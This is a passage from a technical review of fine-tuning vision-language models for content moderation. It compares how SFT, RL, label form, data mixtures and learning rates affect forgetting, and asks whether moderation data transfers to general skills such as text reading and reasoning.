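|---|---|---|
| None | 60.47 | 99.67 |
| MIRage without the general examples | 60.53 | – |
| MIRage | 61.30 | 87.67 |
| MIRage with answers that begin "I'm sorry" | 59.86 | 43.67 |

The full set raised the general average by 0.83 points, and 0.77 of those came from adding the 500 general examples. The reasoned safety examples alone left the average almost unchanged, which is still a good result for safety training. Here the form of the answers seems to have prevented a loss in general capability, while the mixture seems to have produced the gain.

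The last row comes closest to isolating the effect of label form. GPT-4o rewrote the reasoned answers to begin with an apology, while the images and requests stayed the same. The general average fell by only 1.4 points, but accuracy in safe situations halved. The form of a label can therefore strongly affect how often a model helps without lowering its benchmark scores much.

The reasoned answers came from a larger model in the InternVL family, so their style may have suited InternVL2.5-8B. But MIRage also raised the averages of three models from other families by 0.4 to 0.7 points, so a close match between the model that wrote the answers and the model being trained was apparently not essential.

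### Why familiar answers should disturb a model less

SFT adjusts the model most on the tokens to which it assigns the lowest probability. If a rationale uses "depicts" where the model would have written "shows", training adjusts the model strongly for a word that has nothing to do with the verdict. A rationale in the model's own style contains fewer such words, so more of the training signal comes from the verdict and the reasons for it.

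Researchers measure how unfamiliar a text is to a model by its perplexity:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(y_i)\right)$$

If every token has a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. If every token has a probability of 0.05, it is 20.

A second argument concerns the direction of the change. Suppose that the model takes one small training step on an example $u$, with learning rate $\eta$. To a first approximation, the log-probability of another answer $v$ changes by

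$$\Delta \log P(v) \approx \eta\, \nabla_\theta \log P(u) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log P(v)$$

The equation is symmetric in $u$ and $v$, so if learning $v$ makes $u$ more likely, learning $u$ also makes $v$ more likely. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, infer that low-perplexity answers are safer to train on, because the model's earlier training has already made them likely. This inference is plausible but not certain, since the equation describes a single step and an answer may be likely because of training unrelated to the ability at risk.

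Training on one fixed wording might even cause wrong verdicts. Suppose a model can word each verdict in two ways. On an image from an earlier task, both wordings of "safe" score 2.0 and both wordings of "unsafe" score 1.5, so the model correctly answers "safe". The new training data always uses the same wording for "unsafe" but alternates between the two for "safe". SFT on this data raises the favoured wording of "unsafe" to 2.5 and lowers the other to 0.5. The model now answers "unsafe" because the favoured wording has the highest score, even though the average score for "unsafe" is still 1.5.

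*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proves that SFT can cause this kind of error even when every label is correct. RL avoids it because it rewards both wordings equally. The proof covers a simple linear model that, unlike any real VLM, starts with no bias toward either wording. But moderation data can have the same imbalance. For instance, LlavaGuard's dataset attaches a stock explanation to images that count as safe only because of an exception.

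### A direct test on Qwen2.5-VL

Zhang, Dong and colleagues tested the idea with jigsaw puzzles. They cut photographs into nine pieces, shuffled them, and trained Qwen2.5-VL to give the pieces' correct order, a task on which it had scored zero. RL used GRPO. SFT used either the bare answer, reasoning that GPT-4o wrote after seeing the answer, or correct reasoning written by the RL-trained model. None of the runs included general data. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model:

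| Test | Original | RL | SFT, bare answers | SFT, GPT-4o's reasoning | SFT, RL model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw puzzles | 0 | 75 | 80 | 78 | 81 |
| RefCOCO (locating objects) | 90.0 | 89.4 | 32.9 | 52.5 | 81.4 |
| DocVQA | 94.4 | 94.4 | 67.1 | 92.1 | 93.5 |
| OCRBench | 83.4 | 83.4 | 51.7 | 80.5 | 81.4 |
| MMStar | 62.8 | 64.4 | 0.0 | 59.1 | 60.4 |
| POPE | 86.2 | 86.0 | 16.3 | 74.1 | 83.1 |
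| MMMU | 51.3 | 50.0 | 22.4 | 46.1 | 48.8 |

All four trained models solved the puzzles about equally well, so the differences in forgetting don't simply reflect how much they learnt. The RL model's reasoning had lower perplexity under the original model than GPT-4o's reasoning did, and fine-tuning on it caused less forgetting on every general test in the table. This is the best evidence that familiar wording protects a VLM from forgetting, because the three SFT runs used the same learning rate and batch size.

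Much of the drop in scores after training on bare answers probably came from the model answering in the wrong format. The scores of 0 on MMStar and 16 on POPE are far below chance. When asked to locate an object, the model often wrote a plain list of numbers, like a puzzle answer, instead of the required record with a box and a label. Training on bare moderation labels could have a similar effect, though the Qwen2-VL models trained on one-word labels for memes lost only a few points.

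Training on reasoning was not always better than training on bare answers. In the 3-billion-parameter model, training on GPT-4o's reasoning lowered the POPE score by 17.5 points, compared with 1.0 for bare answers and 1.4 for the RL model's reasoning. This suggests that adding rationales from another model can make forgetting worse, at least for some abilities.

RL was also much slower, taking 27,360 training steps, compared with 400 for SFT on bare answers and about 3,000 to 4,100 for SFT on reasoning. But a developer may not need to run RL to the end. In another experiment, the team stopped RL after one pass through the data, when the model still solved fewer than 5% of the puzzles. They then used its reasoning, paired with the correct answers, as SFT data. The resulting model solved the puzzles about as well as the others and kept its earlier abilities much better than the model trained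 on GPT-4o's reasoning.

Text models show a similar pattern. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), training on answers written by Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen3 model.

Answers sampled once from the original model may not be enough to prevent forgetting, however. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama and Qwen text models on their own correct answers and still found more forgetting than with RL. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced the forgetting substantially. One explanation is that training changes the model's style, so the old answers gradually stop matching it. This might also be why SafeGuard-VL lost general capability after training on what were presumably its own captions.

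### A lower learning rate as a rival explanation

Some of RL's apparent advantage may come from poorly chosen SFT settings. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, repeated several experiments that had shown severe forgetting, including one in which Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU questions. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, SFT matched RL on MMLU and lost almost nothing elsewhere. In a tool-use experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, similar changes lowered the score on the new task by 1 point but preserved 9 points of general capability.

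Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, but found that the model then learnt too little from SFT. The smaller batches may explain the different result, because they give the model more updates in each pass through the data. SFT does not have to cause as much forgetting as the usual comparisons suggest, but finding settings that avoid it requires testing old abilities as well as the new one.

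Few of the VLM comparisons included such a search. In the jigsaw experiments, the learning rate was $10^{-5}$ for SFT and $10^{-6}$ for RL, so RL's smaller steps could partly explain the gap between the two methods. A lower learning rate might also have prevented some of QwenGuard's losses.

### Form and mixture compared

The evidence doesn't show that the form of the labels matters more than the mixture. In the jigsaw experiments, replacing bare answers with the RL model's reasoning raised the MMMU score from 22 to 49 without any general data. In the bird and aircraft recognition experiments, mixing in general data cut the average loss from 12.4 points to 0.6 with the labels unchanged. Either change can apparently prevent most of a severe loss, perhaps because both stop the model from applying one answer format to everything.

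Replaying general data during training has a practical advantage over lowering the learning rate. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that low rates reduce forgetting but require many more training steps, whereas replay allows fast training without much forgetting. For replay, text generated by the model itself worked as well as its original training data, which most platforms don't have.

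The experiment missing for moderation is to train a VLM on the same images with three types of label, namely bare verdicts, rationales written by another model, and rationales written by the VLM itself. Each type would be tested with and without general data in the training mix. The VLM could produce its own rationales by rewriting existing ones. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) tests this kind of rephrasing on text models learning mathematics and programming.

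But a model's own wording may leave out the details a moderation model most needs to learn. Restoring the explicit details that Qwen2.5-VL's captions omitted raised the UnsafeBench score from 53 to 67 but lowered the general average by another 1.1 points. Selecting answers only for low perplexity would therefore remove some unfamiliar words that are worth training on.

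## Whether moderation data improves text reading and reasoning

Moderation training could also improve a model's general ability, since reading a phone number under a watermark involves text reading, and explaining why a meme is hateful involves reasoning about an image. If these skills carry over to ordinary tasks, moderation data might offset some of the harm it does. This can be tested best for text reading, because Zhang and colleagues measured both specialised and general text reading at several points in Xuanwu's training.

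### Reading disguised text

The team built a test of 2,504 images that imitate the ways spammers disguise text. The table gives the share of banned characters that each model read correctly. In the fused images, AI generation blends the text into the picture. The team tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's much larger general model, without extra training.

| Disguise | Images | After pre-training | After mid-training | Finished Xuanwu | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
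|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting | 791 | 71.81 | 88.50 | 88.86 | 89.53 |
| Heavy watermarks | 384 | 64.42 | 66.47 | 93.13 | 63.77 |
| Small text | 380 | 77.48 | 91.39 | 91.76 | 92.82 |
| Noise | 357 | 57.75 | 69.92 | 79.09 | 73.27 |
| Warped text | 243 | 57.56 | 74.05 | 81.81 | 75.27 |
| AI-generated fused images | 191 | 22.69 | 21.66 | 32.83 | 26.06 |
| Combined layouts | 98 | 63.47 | 73.45 | 74.62 | 74.31 |
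| Long images | 60 | 57.93 | 68.65 | 79.22 | 80.15 |
| Overall | 2,504 | 63.75 | 75.35 | 82.82 | 76.72 |

Mid-training raised overall recall by 11.6 points, while the score on OCRBench, the general test of text reading, rose only from 82.9 to 83.5, or about six more correct answers out of 1,000. Even that small gain may not come from moderation data, because mid-training also replayed a 10% sample of the pre-training data. About 15% of the raw pre-training data consisted of transcription and questions about text in images. If the sample was representative, mid-training included about 260,000 such examples, slightly more than the 257,000 adversarial ones.

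The improvement wasn't even across types of disguised text either. Handwriting accounts for almost half of the overall gain, and some of that was probably recovery, because Xuanwu was 8 points worse at handwriting after pre-training than InternVL's comparable checkpoint. Recall on watermarks rose by only 2 points, even though mid-training included 50,000 synthetic examples made mainly from watermarked images. On fused images, where the text looks like part of the scenery, recall fell by 1 point. That change is too small to mean much on 191 images, but it does show that getting better at handwriting and small print didn't help with fused text.

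The pattern reversed in the next stage, SFT, which included about 494,000 examples of ordinary text and document reading and only 39,000 adversarial ones. Adversarial recall rose by about 1 point, to 76.42%, while OCRBench reached 89.8 in the finished model. RL may have contributed, but SFT is the more likely cause, because it used training data from DocVQA, ChartQA, TextVQA and other public datasets from which OCRBench takes many of its questions. The later rise in OCRBench therefore can't be credited to moderation data.

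General reading ability seems to help with disguised text. Gemini had no training on Hello Group's moderation tasks, yet it slightly outscored the finished Xuanwu on handwriting, small text and long images. About three quarters of Xuanwu's overall lead over Gemini comes from watermarks. The comparison isn't entirely independent, since Gemini helped annotate some of Xuanwu's training data.

### The character-matching reward

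In the RL stage, Xuanwu earned a reward for each answer with three equal parts: the right spam label, the right format, and the right characters. The last part is

$$R_{\text{ocr}} = 1 - \frac{N_{\text{extra}} + N_{\text{missed}}}{\max(N_{\text{written}},\, N_{\text{true}})}$$

where $N_{\text{extra}}$ counts the characters that the model invented, $N_{\text{missed}}$ the banned characters that it left out, and the other two terms the lengths of its answer and of the true text. Suppose that an image hides the account name VX7731.

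| Model's answer | Invented | Missed | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| VX7731 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| VX773 | 0 | 1 | 0.83 |
| VX7738 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| VX7137 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (nothing) | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| AB4455 | 6 | 6 | −1 |

Partial credit is useful in GRPO because, with an all-or-nothing reward, eight imperfect readings of a difficult watermark would all score zero and the model would learn nothing from them. The formula also discourages guessing, since a six-character answer with fewer than three correct characters scores lower than no answer.

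The formula compares the two texts as unordered collections of characters, so an answer with the digits in the wrong order gets a full score, as the fourth row shows. This hardly matters for moderation, where it is usually enough to know that the image contains contact details, but it would matter on an invoice, where 1,370 and 1,730 are different totals. The reward therefore trains a slightly different skill from the one that general reading tests measure.

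RL raised adversarial recall from 76.42% to 82.82% and lowered the false positive rate from 0.12% to 0.08%. The team didn't test the three parts of the reward separately, so the character reward may not account for all of the improvement. They also didn't publish results for each type of disguise just before RL. Between mid-training and the finished model, results on watermarks improved by 27 points, which accounts for more than half of the overall gain, while results on handwriting and small text barely changed.

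### Reasoning and instruction following

The 148,000 instruction-following examples added during mid-training are the obvious explanation for Xuanwu's gain on IFEval at that stage. They may also have helped on MathVista by teaching the model to give its answers in the requested form, so neither gain is clear evidence of transfer from moderation data.

The remaining multimodal scores barely changed, though they should also have risen if moderation data had improved visual reasoning in general. The mid-training results are also weak evidence about the effect of reasoning data, because Zhang and colleagues describe adding step-by-step explanations only in SFT and RL.

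Training on explanations doesn't reliably improve even the verdicts. In *ExPO-HM*, Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL to detect hateful memes, using either bare labels or the model's own reasoned answers that ended in the correct verdict. Training on bare labels gave better detection, even when the model had to explain before deciding. Ordinary GRPO also did worse than SFT on labels. The explanations often named the wrong target or rule, and rewarding the final yes or no did little to correct them.

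Their own method starts with detailed labels, such as who a meme attacks and how, and puts a policy manual in the prompt. GRPO then trains the model on those detailed questions before adding the yes-or-no question. It also rewards explanations that lead to a confident, correct decision. The measure of confidence is the entropy of the decision $d$ once the model has written its explanation $e$:

$$H = -\sum_d P(d \mid e)\,\log P(d \mid e)$$

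If the model assigns 98% probability to the right verdict after the explanation, $H$ is about 0.10 and the explanation gets the full bonus. If it assigns only 80%, $H$ is 0.50 and there is no bonus. A confident wrong verdict brings a penalty.

This method improved F1 by up to 15% over ordinary GRPO. Several training schedules worked about equally well as long as the detailed questions came first, so knowledge of targets and types of attack seems to carry over to the simpler decision. In *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026), adding detailed labels and explanations to SFT on Hateful Memes raised F1 less, from 0.75 to 0.77. Reasoning distilled from a model brought a further gain, so explanations may help more when they come from a better source. These gains are all in judging memes, and they don't show that a model reasons better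 about anything else.

### Transfer between meme datasets

If training on one moderation task doesn't help with another, it is unlikely to help with reading charts. Mei, Chen and colleagues, who developed RA-HMD, tested whether training on one set of memes helps with others, using six sets. They trained Qwen2-VL-7B on Hateful Memes with plain SFT and tested it on the other five. For the test on Hateful Memes, they trained it on HarMeme instead. The figures in the table are accuracy unless marked F1.

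| Test | Untrained | SFT on a different dataset | SFT on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | 63.2 | 64.1 | 78.6 |
| HarMeme (COVID-19) | 64.1 | 55.2 | 85.9 |
| MAMI (misogyny) | 58.5 | 61.9 | 72.4 |
| Harm-P (US politics) | 55.5 | 54.7 | 85.9 |
| MultiOFF (offensive memes), F1 | 35.9 | 29.7 | 55.5 |
| PrideMM (LGBTQ+ themes), F1 | 62.9 | 63.6 | 74.9 |

When the model was trained and tested on the same dataset, every score improved by at least 12 points. Training on a different dataset gave no consistent gain, and accuracy on HarMeme fell by 9 points. Even the increase on MAMI is doubtful, because AUC there fell from 76.2 to 71.1, meaning the model became worse at ranking misogynistic memes above harmless ones.

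Tuning on one meme dataset did, however, make the model's vectors more useful for classifying memes from another. When RA-HMD's vote among similar labelled memes used examples from the new dataset, it was 72.4% accurate on HarMeme with the untrained model's vectors. It was 75.4% accurate with vectors from the model tuned on Hateful Memes, although that model's own answers had become worse. On Hateful Memes, tuning on HarMeme raised the vote's accuracy from 64.5% to 67.1%. The model apparently learned to detect features that matter in other memes, but its yes-or-no answers still followed the first dataset's definition of hateful.

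Joint training didn't help either. A single model trained with RA-HMD on all six datasets averaged 81.8% accuracy, the same as six models trained separately. MultiOFF has only 445 training memes, so it should have gained the most from the extra data, but the joint model scored 0.7 points lower on it, a difference of about one meme.

### TikTok's captions, questions and step-by-step verdicts

The TikTok study that trained on 920,000 examples gives a more favourable result for transfer, although only in one of its two models. Wang, Sun and colleagues took 50,000 violating and 50,000 allowed videos for each of three problems. They broke each moderation guideline into simple questions, such as whether a video shows private body parts, and had a VLM write three kinds of training example:

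- captions that describe a video with one problem in mind
- answers to the simple questions, with explanations
- step-by-step verdicts that go through all the questions and flag the video if any answer is yes

The team removed answers and verdicts that disagreed with the human labels, then tried three training schedules. The first used only captions and kept the language model frozen. The second mixed all three kinds of example and trained the whole model. The third, a two-stage schedule, ran the first and then the second. The table shows accuracy before any fine-tuning for a particular problem. Half of the test videos were violations, so guessing would score 50%.

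| Model and training | Sexually suggestive | Unoriginal | Fake engagement | Shocking (new problem) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B, untrained | 70.7 | 49.6 | 48.7 | 71.2 |
| captions only | 74.5 | 65.7 | 48.1 | 71.2 |
| all mixed | 82.1 | 78.9 | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| two-stage | 80.7 | 80.5 | 71.1 | 77.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, untrained | 74.2 | 51.7 | 53.8 | 74.9 |
| captions only | 76.5 | 51.6 | 49.3 | 73.9 |
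| all mixed | 81.6 | 75.4 | 73.3 | 72.1 |
| two-stage | 80.8 | 76.1 | 76.0 | 73.9 |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 75.7 | 66.0 | 64.2 | 74.6 |

Both models learnt the three problems they trained on. LLaVA-OneVision's gain on shocking content is probably too large to be due to chance, but it started below Qwen and GPT-4o on this problem, so training may have given it abilities that those stronger models already had.

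Training on captions alone did not improve LLaVA's performance on the new problem, so its gain depended on the questions, the step-by-step verdicts or the training of the language model. The experiment can't separate their effects.

The score counted only the first word of Qwen's answer, so it may also have missed some of what Qwen learnt. Wang, Sun and colleagues found that Qwen sometimes gave the wrong verdict and then a correct explanation. In one case it answered "yes" to whether a video broke the rule on unoriginal content, then explained that the video looked original.

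The team also claims that pre-training halves the labelled data needed for a new problem. After pre-training, LLaVA-OneVision reached 95.4% accuracy on shocking content with half of the fine-tuning data, compared with 89.9% for the original model with all of it. But the pre-trained model did no better with all the data than with half, and the team didn't report the original model's accuracy with half, so the second half of the data may have been unnecessary for both models.

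The accuracy gain may come mostly from a better-placed decision threshold. The original model's AUC was already 99.18%, and pre-training raised it only to 99.31%, so both models almost always ranked violations above other videos. Only 10% of the fine-tuning examples were violations, compared with half of the test videos. A model trained on that mixture will tend to flag too few test videos, which a platform could correct by lowering the threshold.

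### Image-classification data in general models

The clearest example of labels improving a more general skill comes from ordinary image classification. *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* (Zhang, Unell and colleagues, 2024) found that LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly named the object in only 22.8% of pictures from ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 categories. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal vectors got 77.1% right. The model therefore held most of the information it needed but usually couldn't turn it into the right name.

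The team trained LLaVA on 1.28 million ImageNet labels together with the model's 665,000 ordinary instruction examples. They then tested it on 2,000 multiple-choice questions that require recognising an object without asking for its name, such as which continent the animal in a picture comes from.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | about 38% |
| Trained on ImageNet labels and instruction data | 49.8% |
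| Trained on ImageNet labels alone | 30.6% |
| Original model, told what the object is | 55.9% |

Training on a mixture of category labels and general data recovered about two thirds of the accuracy that the original model lost through poor recognition. Training on the labels alone left the model not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Similarly, labels that name extremist symbols might help a model answer other questions about those symbols, provided the training also includes general data. But the ImageNet questions covered the same 1,000 categories as the labels, so the result doesn't show that labels improve unrelated skills. In the bird and aircraft experiments, mixing category labels with general data didn't noticeably improve performance on charts, documents or mathematics.

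Sachdeva, Uppal and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Transfer in Vision-Language Models*, looked at transfer more broadly. They used LoRA to train Qwen2.5-VL on one of 13 BLINK tasks at a time and tested it on the others. To compare easy and hard tasks, they measured the share of the remaining gap to a perfect score that training closed:

$$\text{PGF} = \frac{a_{\text{after}} - a_{\text{before}}}{100 - a_{\text{before}}}$$

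Rises from 60% to 70% and from 80% to 85% both give 0.25. Training on one task improved performance on some other tasks and harmed it on others. The benefits grew with model size from 3 to 32 billion parameters, while the harms showed no clear trend. The TikTok team also saw larger gains in 7-billion-parameter models than in 0.5-billion ones, so most moderation studies, which use small models, may underestimate the potential for useful transfer.

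These results don't clearly predict how well training on moderation data would transfer. Tasks that, like moderation, require a judgement about a whole image transferred better than those about single points or crops. But basic perceptual tasks such as judging depth transferred better than those that depend on meaning, and moderation depends heavily on meaning.

### Labels, transcriptions, descriptions and reasoning

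The best comparison of labels with descriptions again comes from ordinary images. Yu and colleagues retrained the module that connects LLaVA's image encoder to its language model, using either long captions or text naming the object's exact category. Both versions then received the usual instruction training. The table shows each version's change from the original LLaVA, in points.

| Test | Long captions | Category names |
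|---|---|---|
| POPE (whether objects are present) | +1.7 | +0.3 |
| TextVQA (reading text in photographs) | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| GQA | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Bird species | +0.2 | +0.7 |
| Car models | +0.3 | +1.2 |
| Dog breeds | +0.1 | +1.1 |

Captions helped more with general tasks, and category names helped more with naming categories. The differences were small but went the same way on all six tests. Similarly, Pang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fine-Grained Recognition with Large Visual Language Models*, found that training on short category answers sometimes failed to improve the factual accuracy of a model's longer answers, or reduced it. Adding background descriptions and open-ended questions raised factual accuracy by 6% to 12%.

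Descriptions are therefore the kind of moderation data most likely to improve general vision, but probably only if they describe the whole image. TikTok's captions each focused on one problem, and training on them did not help with a new problem. SafeGuard-VL's captions were written to bring out harmful details, and training on them lowered the average score for general capability.

Xuanwu's OCRBench score rose after training on ordinary documents, but its adversarial training hardly affected the score. A platform that wants to improve a model's general reading should therefore transcribe ordinary posts too, with the text in the correct order.

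A model trained on verdict labels mostly learns one policy's categories. The labels can also help it answer other questions about the same things when the training mixture includes general data, but they don't reliably help even with another set of memes.

Reasoning about violations may have helped LLaVA-OneVision with a new moderation problem, but no study shows that it improves mathematics or chart reading. The closest result is MIRage's small general gain, nearly all of which came from adding 500 general questions.
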